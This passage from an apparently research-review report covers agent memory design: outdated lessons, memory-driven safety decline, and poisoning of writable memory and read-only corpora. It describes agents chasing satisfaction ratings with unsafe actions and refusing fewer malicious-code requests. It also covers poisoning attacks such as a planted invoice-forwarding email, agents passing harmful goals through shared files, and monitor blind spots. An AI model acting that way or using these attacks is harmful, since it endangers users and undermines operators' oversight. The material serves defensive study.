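Replacing an old entry with a newer one did not solve the problem in the simulation, because the agent recorded only methods that had succeeded. The old lesson kept producing failures, and a failure could not overwrite it. The repair that Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues propose is to count the evidence for and against each lesson. If s episodes have supported a lesson and f have contradicted it, its estimated reliability is

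q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and the system retires the lesson when q falls below 0.3. This would be slow on its own. A lesson with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions before the system retired it. A second rule therefore considers only recent outcomes and can retire a lesson after as few as three. With both rules, the simulated agent succeeded in 0.950 of the tasks during the reversal. It has to recognise that two entries are about the same thing, however, and its success fell to 0.777 when the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels it used for this.

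In a related test, a user's preferences reversed. Append-only memory scored 0.138 and no memory scored 0.837. The repaired memory scored 0.872 during the reversal, but over the whole test it was no better than having no memory. The agent could presumably get most of what it needed from the user's recent feedback.

Tests with outdated Wikipedia passages showed that language models make the same kind of mistake. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar effect with stored memories. When the current version of a fact appeared beside an unrelated memory, Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen3 both answered all 74 questions correctly. When an older version of the fact replaced the unrelated memory, Qwen2.5 answered 33 correctly and Qwen3 answered 65. At least one of the "current" facts was false, naming Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The older version named the real author,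 Beaumarchais, so the models' training may have made them more likely to choose it.

An agent can also overlook a correct memory. In the harder tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent was shown the latest value in 55 episodes and acted on it in only 30 of them.

Letting a model clean up its store has risks too. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system in which each new statement prompts a model to keep, rewrite or delete the most similar entries. The model sometimes deleted facts about other subjects that the new statement did not affect. For 13.3% of the facts in the test, the search results no longer contained any version of the fact.

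### When should an agent stop writing?

The right point to stop writing to memory varies. On ScienceWorld, performance peaked near step 20, while the bank agent that received corrections had its best round after nearly 300 conversations. An operator would have to find the peak by testing, for example by saving a snapshot of the memory at intervals and running the agent with each one on a fixed set of cases. If the score falls clearly, the operator can restore an earlier snapshot. The test cases need to differ from the ones that produced the lessons, because an overfitted memory can do well on exact repeats. Task scores alone would not show other changes, such as the agent becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests.

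There is a stronger case for having the agent stop rewriting its lessons but keep recording what happens. If the raw records are kept, an operator can discard a bad set of lessons and write a new one from the full history in a single pass. The 19-puzzle experiment supports this, although it used correct solutions and puzzles whose rules never changed. Sorting the records by task type first should also help, since Zhang and colleagues got better results when they consolidated each type separately.

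Stopping all writing would leave outdated lessons in memory, and such lessons hurt the append-only agent when the correct tool changed. If the bank freezes its agent's memory and then raises the card fee, the bank still has to remove the note with the old fee. An employee or an automatic check could do this without letting the agent rewrite the rest.

These experiments can't show whether the bank would do better with a corpus written by people, because neither included a store that a human curator had written or checked. The fixed stores in the *DeltaMem* test came from the agents' own training runs. In the puzzle test, a language model wrote the one-pass memory, though it worked from correct solutions that the researchers supplied. Both comparisons concern when an agent should stop changing material that a model wrote.

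## Can written memory change an agent's safety behaviour?

An agent can become more willing to do things it should refuse even as its task scores rise. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found this in a coding agent that had learned only from ordinary software work. Nobody had attacked the agent or planted hostile text in its memory.

### A coding agent that refused less

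An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and summarized its attempts as written strategies. The researchers then sent the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as ransomware and spyware, with and without those strategies in its context. Another language model graded each response on a scale from a clear refusal to working malware.

| | No memory | With memory | With memory, told to treat it as reference only |
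|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Software problems solved | 46% | 60% | 60% |

The memory made the agent better at its job, but refusals fell from 159 of the 160 requests to 87, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The grading scale includes scores for irrelevant and half-finished code, so the agent often stopped refusing without producing anything that worked.

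The prompts with and without memory also differed in their instructions. Both told the model it was a helpful coding assistant, but the prompt with memory also encouraged it to learn from past successes and use them to complete the current task. That encouragement could lower refusals by itself, and Shao and colleagues report no control that kept the encouragement but replaced the strategies with irrelevant text.

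For the last column, the researchers told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. This recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost in refusals and did not reduce performance on the software problems. The paper's appendix describes combining this instruction with warnings about safe code, so the warnings may account for some of the recovery.

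A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed a similar drop in refusals with a different memory system. Its refusal rate was already low at 46.3% and fell to 11.9%, while the rate of successful attacks rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

### Repeating what earned praise

Shao and colleagues also tested whether records of past ratings lead an agent to chase good ratings. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the prompt defined success as a high satisfaction score, listed how often each available action had achieved one, and described three past successes and three failures. The agent then received a new request.

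In one customer-service case, refunds had a recorded success rate of 99.5%, and explanations of policy had a rate of 2%. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order. In a medical case, past users had given terrible ratings after the agent sent them to an emergency room for what proved to be false alarms. When a new user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini recommended rest, deep breathing and plenty of water, and justified this by the satisfaction scores. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call 911 in a slightly different version of the same emergency.

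The table gives the number of responses that an AI judge classed as unsafe in one of three runs. For each model, human judges disagreed with the AI judge on at most two of the 40 cases.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
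| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

The paper reports that top models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose unsafe actions in more than 60% of cases. In this run, the seven models together exceeded that rate, at 68%, but those two did not. Telling the agents to treat their memories as references reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

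Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes make a model's safety training override the records. This explanation fits finance, where one user asks for advice on stealing from a grandmother's retirement account. It fits medicine less well, since 50 of 70 medical responses were unsafe, compared with 56 of 70 in sales.

No model gave an unsafe response without memory, even though the prompt still defined success as a high satisfaction score, so the scoring rule alone was not enough to cause the behaviour. But an agent without records could not know which actions scored well. The judge was also asked whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If the researchers used the same question for the runs without memory, a bad response in those runs could hardly have counted as unsafe.

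The histories were also deliberately extreme, so the results show what models do with badly skewed records, but not how often a working agent would collect such records by itself.

### One refund in a hundred rounds

To see whether an agent would form such a habit from its own experience, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B play both a customer and a service agent for 100 rounds. After each round, an evaluator's score and comments went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, they tested the agent on the same ten queries.

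The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when the unsafe rate jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that it had come to associate refunds with good ratings.

This is one simulation with ten test queries, and the researchers did not rerun it with that refund deleted. The scoring is also unclear, because the evaluator instructions printed in the appendix can't be the ones used for refunds. They are about the sale of a drone and give a high score only if the seller lies about it.

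The suggested mechanism is still plausible, but it depends on the feedback. If the bank's agent learns from customer ratings and gets five stars for waiving a fee it should have charged, it might store the rule "WHEN a customer complains about a fee, THEN waive it." The database check that Tablan and colleagues used as feedback would avoid this, because an improper waiver would fail the check and a correct refusal would pass even if it annoyed the customer.

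### An agent that rewrites its own setup

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for studying what agents choose to store, a question the hand-written histories do not answer. It uses a personal assistant for a fictional user whose email, calendar, health and financial records fill 89 files.

The assistant first does five ordinary tasks. It gets feedback on whether it completed each one, has up to three attempts, and may rewrite one part of its own setup. The researchers then switch off all writing and give it five safety tests, each of which it could complete without doing anything unsafe. A copy that never updated itself takes the same tests. An assistant might learn to combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record when preparing for a doctor's appointment, which becomes a problem if it combines the same records for a request from the user's employer.

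In a third of these 48 sequences, the assistant can edit its standing instructions. In another third, it can edit its procedures for keeping and finding memories, and in the rest, its reusable tools and skills. All of these outlast the session, so they are writable memory in the broad sense. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

In 720 safety tests, the self-updating assistants completed 340 tasks (47.2%), while their unchanged copies completed 257 (35.7%). The self-updating assistants failed on safety in 316 tests (43.9%), and the unchanged copies had no safety failures.

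That zero mostly reflects how the researchers chose the tests. They started from tasks that the unchanged copy had completed safely. They then used an automated search to rewrite each prompt up to five times to find a version that the updated assistant failed and the copy did not. Das and colleagues warn that the results do not represent all the paths an agent might take.

A fairer comparison counts every test version the search tried. The updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the copies failed 833 times (24%). The 8-percentage-point difference may still be too high, because the search targeted failures by the updated assistants. Many versions were also rewrites of the same prompt, so the paper's very small p-values overstate how certain the result is.

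Tools and skills had the highest failure rate in the selected tests, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory procedures. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when the caller asked, although it should have removed them by default. Failure rates varied more between models than between kinds of store. With memory procedures, Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0% of the tests and Grok 4.3 failed 18.8%.

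The assistants saw whether they had completed the task, but not their safety scores. Many operators probably collect more task feedback than safety feedback, but a bank that also recorded privacy complaints might end up with a different memory store. The benchmark doesn't test this. Kimi K2.5 judged every answer, including its own.

Das and colleagues tried to catch the failures with a software monitor that inspected the model's written reasoning before the model responded. On a held-out set of Kimi K2.5's responses, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures that came from instructions or memory procedures, but only 54.8% of those from tools and skills. A faulty tool can do harm even when the model's reasoning for using it looks harmless.

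### Is the cause writing or reading?

When the assistants failed those safety tests, they could no longer write to memory. The coding agent was also reading a finished set of strategies. Writing to memory can affect a frozen model only through the text it later retrieves, so a fixed store with the same contents should have the same effect.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using two of the systems from the *DeltaMem* comparison. Agent Workflow Memory built its store from 812 harmless web tasks, after which the store stayed fixed, while ReasoningBank kept writing to its store throughout 106 harmless tasks. They then gave the agents 100 harmful browser tasks. The table shows the percentage that each agent carried out. In the last column, the agent had no memory but received longer instructions, to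 check whether a longer prompt caused any difference.

| Model | No memory | Fixed store | Growing store | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 79 | 68 |

The fixed store reduced safety about as much as the growing one, so an agent can become less safe without writing to memory. The comparison doesn't rule out that writing does further harm, because the two systems store different kinds of text from different numbers of tasks.

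Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise of six tasks in 100 would be weak evidence alone, but the fixed store raised the rate of harmful actions for all seven models in the study, on this test and on two others. The increases ranged from 3 to 12 percentage points on a set of dangerous household tasks, and from 2 to 7 on a broader set of web tasks.

These results from other memory systems and models support the finding from the coding agent. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are newer than the coding agent's. The effects are also roughly comparable in size, with successful attacks on the coding agent rising by 20 points and harmful browser tasks by 5 to 16 points.

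The longer instructions made little difference, which suggests that the content of the memories was responsible. However, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write the extra instructions, and the clarifications and constraints it added may have made the agents a little more careful. Neutral text of the same length would have been a better control.

### Why harmless records have this effect

The stored lessons contained nothing dangerous. In one household example, the user asks the agent to pour water over an alarm clock and switch it on. The agent retrieves advice to locate an object before using it and a note that a few unnecessary steps do no harm. Zhao and colleagues argue that such lessons push the agent towards acting because they describe how to complete a task and never when to refuse one. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more lessons at once.

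Hired annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these cases to stored actions that were risky in the new setting, such as lighting something, or to generic procedures, such as opening a container and putting an object inside.

In 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task because its answer was malformed, and memory mainly fixed the format. This made the agent more competent but not necessarily less cautious. The share of these cases was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its household result probably overstates how much its judgement changed.

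If records of completed tasks encourage action, records of refusals should discourage it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by mixing experience from 50 harmful tasks into the growing store. With GPT-4o, records of the agent carrying out those tasks made it less safe. Records of refusals largely prevented the rise in harmful actions, even when the store also contained records of the agent carrying out harmful tasks. But the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks, apparently because it had started refusing harmless requests. Similarly, a bank's agent that stored many cases of suspected fraud could start turning away customers who had forgotten a password.

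Unsafe behaviour did not decline with more experience. In a longer test with Qwen3-32B, its rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps of harmless work. That increase is small, and much of the harm in the other tests appeared early.

### What removing write permission would achieve

The experiments do not directly support the conclusion that agents should have read-only corpora. Their baseline was an agent that had no memory or had never updated itself, and none of them compared writable memory with a corpus of human-written policies.

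Fixed content can mislead an agent. The clearest example is the 40 cases about satisfaction scores, where people wrote the records and the agent only read them, much like a read-only corpus with a careless curator. Shao and colleagues also gave models a fixed, publicly released store of about 1,300 plans, then set them 30 tasks whose tools did not work. Qwen3-Coder-480B made up a result in 22 tasks with the store and 19 without it, while GPT-4.1 did so in 21 with it and 18 without. A difference of three tasks is too small to rely on, but it gives no reason to think that a store is safe because it is fixed.

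If the bank copied its agent's successful conversations into a read-only corpus, it should expect much the same effect as if the agent had stored them itself. Whether the agent can write to the corpus doesn't affect how the model reads a record that refunds work 99.5% of the time.

A policy corpus might do better, because the bank's documents state when an action is forbidden and what the agent must check first, and they don't rate actions by how pleased customers were. But a manual also consists largely of instructions for getting things done, and it could easily contain generic procedures like the ones the annotators blamed. Human-written procedures may therefore also make an agent somewhat more willing to act, though probably less so if each one includes its conditions for refusal.

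An experiment could settle this by giving the same model four stores of equal length: neutral text, human-written policies, a frozen copy of an agent's records, and a store that the agent keeps updating. The harmful requests and the instructions for using the store would have to stay the same. If the policies raised harmful behaviour as much as the frozen records did, the cause would be procedural text in general. If only the agent's records raised it, the bank would have a good reason to keep them out of its corpus.

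These studies support one advantage of removing write permission, which is that the bank can test the store before using it. In the refund simulation, the tests up to round 50 did not predict what the agent would do at round 60. If the researchers had frozen the memory at round 50, that refund could not have entered it. An agent with a frozen store could still fail on a kind of request that nobody tested, but it would not acquire a new habit from the store between tests. A safety test of writable memory covers only what the store contained that day, so the bank would have to repeat the test as the agent writes.

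Nobody knows how often any of this happens in deployed agents. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that an agent can later treat a passing interaction as established knowledge once it is in memory, but they say research has not established how common such failures are in practice. The experiments in this section used simulated users, and language models did most of the grading. An operator could get better evidence about its own agent fairly easily by running a fixed set of requests that the agent should refuse, once with the store attached and once without it.

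## Which design is easier to poison?

Poisoning means planting text in an agent's store so that later sessions will trust it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines it for retrieval systems as adding crafted documents to the store without changing the model or the retriever. An agent with writable memory adds them itself by saving crafted text it read during a task, while the curator of a read-only corpus adds them by collecting a source that the attacker has already altered.

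If an agent has no writable memory, hostile text can affect only the session in which the agent reads it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the statement as a preference might leak every invoice from then on.

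### Text that the agent saves itself

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a memory into six phases, and the invoice email could pass through all of them:

1. **Write:** the agent saves the false preference.
2. **Store:** consolidation merges it with real preferences and drops the detail that it came from a stranger.
3. **Retrieve:** weeks later, the user asks the agent to send an invoice, and the retriever returns the entry.
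4. **Execute:** the agent forwards a copy to the attacker.
5. **Share and propagate:** other agents that use the same store do likewise.
6. **Forget and roll back:** somebody notices, and the operator has to find the entry and everything derived from it.

A filter that checks one session at a time never sees both the email and the leak.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured how often such attacks succeed. Their benchmark has 3,240 cases, each with hostile text in a file, email, web page or similar source. They checked whether the agent saved the harmful instruction, then started a new session with a related request. The last column below gives the product of the two measured rates for each kind of attack, averaged across all kinds.

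| Agent | Saved the instruction | Followed it later, if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | about 43% |

Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. The researchers often gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as external data, so the rates could differ when an agent finds the text by itself.

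Dash and colleagues tested these attacks against four filters built to catch hidden instructions. The best filter caught 84% of the attacks with overt signs of manipulation, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems by planting a text once, in the first task, and following it over many later tasks. The table covers 93 task sequences, each within one area such as banking or travel, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. "Tuned" means that an automated process revised the text to work against the memory system being tested.

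| Memory system | Later tasks affected, untuned | Later tasks affected, tuned | Sequences affected at least once, untuned | Sequences affected at least once, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

Much of the difference between systems comes from how often they retrieve the poison. With the untuned text, A-MEM returned some of the poison in 90% of later tasks, and Graphiti did so in 33%. Once the poison was in its context, the agent acted on it about 23% of the time with either system.

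The agent's behaviour when it first reads the text poorly predicts its later behaviour. With Graphiti and the tuned text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in the first session in 4.3% of sequences, and in at least one later session in 30.1%.

A memory that already holds harmless content is harder to poison. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and then ran tasks from mixed areas, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, though, it still affected 45% of sequences at least once.

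### Text that enters a corpus before a snapshot

A read-only agent cannot save the false preference from the email. To affect its later sessions, the attacker has to get text into a source before the curator takes the next snapshot. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists possible entry points: Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties. An outsider would struggle to alter the bank's fee policy, but could edit a public page that the bank copies into its corpus.

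The attack fails if another editor corrects the page before the snapshot, but if the correction comes an hour after it, the agent keeps retrieving the false version until the next refresh.

For the attack to succeed, the retriever must then select the planted text, and the text must sway the model's answer (*Needle-in-RAG*, 2026). The text can do harm without giving any instruction. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document resembling the user's question can push the correct one out of the top results. According to earlier work that *DenialRAG* reviews, one document can be enough to produce a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

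Lin and colleagues report that an older attack, AgentPoison (2024), succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. One planted document among the bank's 698 would be 0.14%. But AgentPoison works only if the attacker can already write to the store, and getting that access may be the hardest step when the corpus is curated.

In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), three volunteers with experience editing Wikipedia judged whether each of 150 planted passages, 50 from each of three attack methods, would probably survive a first review. They thought 78% of the passages from the newest method would, compared with 34% and 12% for the two older ones. The volunteers did not see an account history or the surrounding article, and nobody tried the passages on Wikipedia itself. The paper calls the result suggestive, which seems right, since it shows that a passage can look plausible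 to an editor but doesn't measure how often the whole attack would succeed.

Success rates for the later steps can also be inflated if a test counts correct answers as successful attacks. *Architecture Matters* (2026), which compares retrieval systems on 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, excluded 229 questions because the attacker's supposedly wrong answer was also a plausible correct one.

None of these studies let the same attacker choose between the two routes. The 43% figure for Hermes applies when the agent encounters the hostile text, and the 80% figure for AgentPoison applies when the text is already in the store, so comparing them can't show which design is safer.

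### Access, reach and removal

The routes can still be compared by what an attacker needs and what the operator has to do afterwards.

| | Writable memory | Read-only corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text that the agent will read during a task, or a conversation with the agent | Text in a source that the curator will collect |
| Users affected | One, or everyone who shares the memory | Anyone whose question retrieves the text |
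| Persistence | Until someone removes it; the agent may write new copies | Until a refresh leaves it out |
| Removal | Find the entry and everything derived from it | Remove the document and rebuild the index, or restore an earlier snapshot |

Poisoning a corpus can affect more people than poisoning one customer's memory, because a bank would normally use one corpus for all its customers. If customers share a memory, however, an attack on it can also affect more than one of them. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for hospital records whose users all wrote to the same memory. An attacker who only asked it questions got the assistant to write code for the wrong patient on 66.7% of another user's questions. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of only about 30 questions, so the exact rate is uncertain.

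Poison is harder to remove from writable memory, because an agent that acts on a poisoned entry may record what it did. In the *MemoryDojo* sequences with tuned text, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one entry that the agent had written or rewritten after the attack. Deleting the original entry would not have removed these later entries.

Deleting everything derived from the poison can also hurt the agent's performance. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records which sources the agent could see when it wrote each memory. When the agent had summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories and lowered the score on later questions from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of them and lowered the score from 31.8 to 30.7. An operator who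 expects to need deletion should therefore have the agent write memories from small pieces of conversation.

A read-only corpus avoids most of this as long as nobody copies the agent's output into it. The operator still has to find the bad document, but Lin and colleagues cite work showing that a wrong answer can be traced to its source when the corpus is static. After the operator removes the document, the next refresh will bring the false text back if it is still on the public page.

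### What a defence costs

An operator could withhold every memory that came from an untrusted source. Li and colleagues warn that withholding whole records can reduce authorised use by up to 40 points, citing *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026). The figure appears to come from a test in which agents carried out 93.1% of legitimate requests without a filter and 53.2% with one.

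The agents in that test kept records of who could approve purchases, security measures and trades, and they made mistakes during routine updates without anyone attacking them. The filter deleted any record that cited a message from someone without the power to grant permission. This lowered unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the filter also deleted valid approvals that cited a colleague as well.

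The 40-point loss is across all requests combined, so "up to" is misleading. In procurement, legitimate actions fell from 96.2% to 12.8%, a loss of 83 points, and in finance they fell from 98.8% to 28.0%. In cybersecurity, the filter changed nothing.

Cerruti and colleagues got a better result by rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates. Unauthorised actions fell to 4.9% and legitimate ones rose slightly, to 95.2%, though the model had to read up to three times as much text. Rebuilding might work less well against an attacker, because the model would read the hostile text again each time.

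SAFE-Mem keeps untrusted text but limits what the agent may use it for. It splits memories into single claims and ranks their possible uses from weakest to strongest: a description, a fact about someone, a preference, a rule and a permission. Each claim has a kind κ, which is what it purports to be, and an authority α, which is the strongest kind its source may establish. Its effective level is

λ = min( κ, α )

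A third label, the scope, records whom the authority covers. Suppose a web page says that the bank has approved a payment service. The claim is presented as a permission, but a web page can supply only descriptions, so its level is "description". The agent can report the claim but cannot treat the service as approved. A user can raise a claim's level by explicitly asking the agent to remember it.

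Li and colleagues tested this on the attacks from Dash and colleagues, and compared it with TMA-NM, a defence that withholds everything derived from external content. "Recall" is the share of users' explicit requests to remember something for which the agent later gave the correct answer.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: TMA-NM | Attack success: SAFE-Mem | Recall: no defence | Recall: TMA-NM | Recall: SAFE-Mem |
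|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 75.9% | 9.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 9.6% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 2.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 83.1% |

SAFE-Mem blocked nearly as many attacks as TMA-NM without the sharp drop in recall. In the hospital test, the assistant still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of questions, but a check before each tool call stopped any of that code from running. SAFE-Mem removed 2.0% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 71.4% when each user had a separate memory.

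Even with SAFE-Mem, when a harmless document only suggested something about the user, the agent asserted it as fact about half the time, compared with at most 5.3% of cases for TMA-NM. SAFE-Mem also leaves the poison in the store. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent saved the planted memory in 57.6% of attacks, although the memory reached the context for the targeted request in only 2.8%. If an operator moved that store to a system without the labels, the planted text could take effect.

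These are the developers' own results, and they were graded by another language model, whose grades matched human labels 83.5% of the time. SAFE-Mem also doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false interest rate on a public page still counts as a valid answer to a question about what the page says.

### What a read-only permission removes

If the agent has no other place to save text, removing write permission stops the invoice email from affecting later sessions. It also stops one user from planting text for another through conversation and prevents the agent from making further copies of the poison. For an outsider, writable memory is therefore easier to poison than a corpus that only bank staff can edit. The read-only corpus's advantage is much less certain if it copies public pages that the attacker can also edit, and it depends on what the curator checks before a refresh.

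A read-only agent can still obey hostile text in the session where it reads that text. In the *MemoryDojo* sequences with untuned text, agents did so in 21–25% of first sessions, before memory could have any effect. One such session can be enough for an agent to leak an invoice or make an improper payment.

The agent may also have other ways to leave text for its later sessions. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with agents given harmful goals in their system prompts. When the researchers switched off the memory interface, some agents passed those goals on through shared files. The bank would have the same problem if its agent could write in the notes field of a customer's record, so the bank would need to restrict that field as well as the corpus.

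## Who decides what enters a read-only corpus?

People and other programs can edit the corpus that the bank's agent can only read. Some of them are outside the bank, and some can change the agent's answers without editing any documents.

### Five parties with control

The publisher of a source controls its content but can't make the bank copy it into the corpus. If the bank copies a regulator's page on fraud, the regulator can later rewrite the page, and the new text reaches the agent at the next refresh unless somebody checks it first.

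The curator decides what enters a read-only corpus. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes how a team at the physics laboratory CERN would do this. The team would accept only sources that already belong to the experiment's official tools. Experts would give each new document a type, a set of tags and a validity interval, which is the period when it applies. When a new procedure replaces an old one, they would retire the old entry or mark it as obsolete.

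The operator runs the agent and, at a bank, may also be the curator. The operator chooses the retriever, the number of passages the model receives and when a new snapshot goes live. In the formula f( input, R(M, q) ), the curator changes M and the operator changes R. If the operator cuts the number of passages from ten to five, the model no longer receives a document ranked seventh, even though it is still in the corpus.

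A platform vendor may supply both the storage and the search software. If it changes the document encoder, every query could return its results in a different order. Vendors also limit how much a store can hold. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, allows 10,000 documents per store on its platform, up from 2,000 in June 2026, according to its documentation, *Using agent memory*. The platform also adds a note about each store to the agent's system prompt.

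Finally, a scheduled job can import documents automatically. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. An optional job synchronises its documents with shared folders every fifteen minutes. The software computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any character changes, and rebuilds the whole index when it finds a difference. This keeps the assistant current, but a hash can't show whether a change is correct. If nobody reviews the files before the job copies them, anyone who can edit the folders in effect decides what enters the corpus.

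| Party | Can add | Can omit | Can reorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | New text on a page that the curator already collects | Text or pages, by deleting them | By wording a page to match common questions |
| Curator | Any document | Any document | Through titles, tags and the way documents are split |
| Operator | Another corpus or a search tool | Through filters or a lower number of passages | Through the retriever's settings |
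| Platform vendor | Text that its software places around the documents | Through limits on size and storage time | By changing the search software |
| Import job | Whatever is in its source folder | Files that it misses or can't read | Only through what it adds or omits |

Omissions are the hardest of these changes to notice. In the CERN proposal, each answer comes with the identifier, version and timestamp of the passages behind it, which helps a user spot an outdated source but not a missing document. To find a missing document, somebody has to check the record of deletions, which the proposal also includes.

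### A refresh, step by step

A curator can treat a refresh like a software release. The CERN proposal includes versioned snapshots, scheduled re-indexing and a log of corpus changes, and the steps below add tests and a gradual release. In this example, the bank has raised its card fee and wants to add a guide to common frauds.

1. The import job copies the new documents into a holding area that the agent can't search.
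2. The job records each document's provenance: its source, its author, the time of collection and a hash of the exact text.
3. Software compares the new collection with the old snapshot and lists every addition, change and deletion.
4. The employee responsible for card fees approves the new fee, and the fraud team approves the guide. They also check that the old fee document is gone, since a leftover copy can produce wrong answers.
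5. The curator builds a new index and runs the same tests on both snapshots. The tests cover ordinary banking tasks, questions about the new material and requests that the agent should refuse.
6. The operator uses the new snapshot for a small share of conversations, say 5%, and compares errors and complaints.
7. If nothing goes wrong, the operator moves everyone to the new snapshot. It keeps the old one with its index and search settings, so that it can switch back.

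The protein help desk builds each new index in a separate table and then swaps the tables, so the service keeps running during a rebuild. An operator that kept the old table could switch back to it just as quickly.

A gradual release mainly catches common problems. If the bank has 1,000 conversations a day, 50 of them will use the new snapshot. An error that affects one conversation in 500 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in the first three days.

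The procedure also takes time, and most customers still hear the old card fee in the meantime. The bank would therefore need a faster way to correct a single document, perhaps with one approval and a few test questions.

### Why approving the documents is not enough

A reviewer could approve every document and still release a snapshot that makes the agent less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

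For 94.7% of the questions, AI judges found no harmful answer in any of the five paragraphs that the retriever returned. Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of those questions. In one case, a model used a passage about police use of GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the effect of the answer from the effect of the topic. It used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in ordinary Wikipedia articles, and gave the articles directly to five small models so that retriever quality wouldn't affect the results. The table shows how often each model correctly gave the harmful answer.

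| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles without it | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
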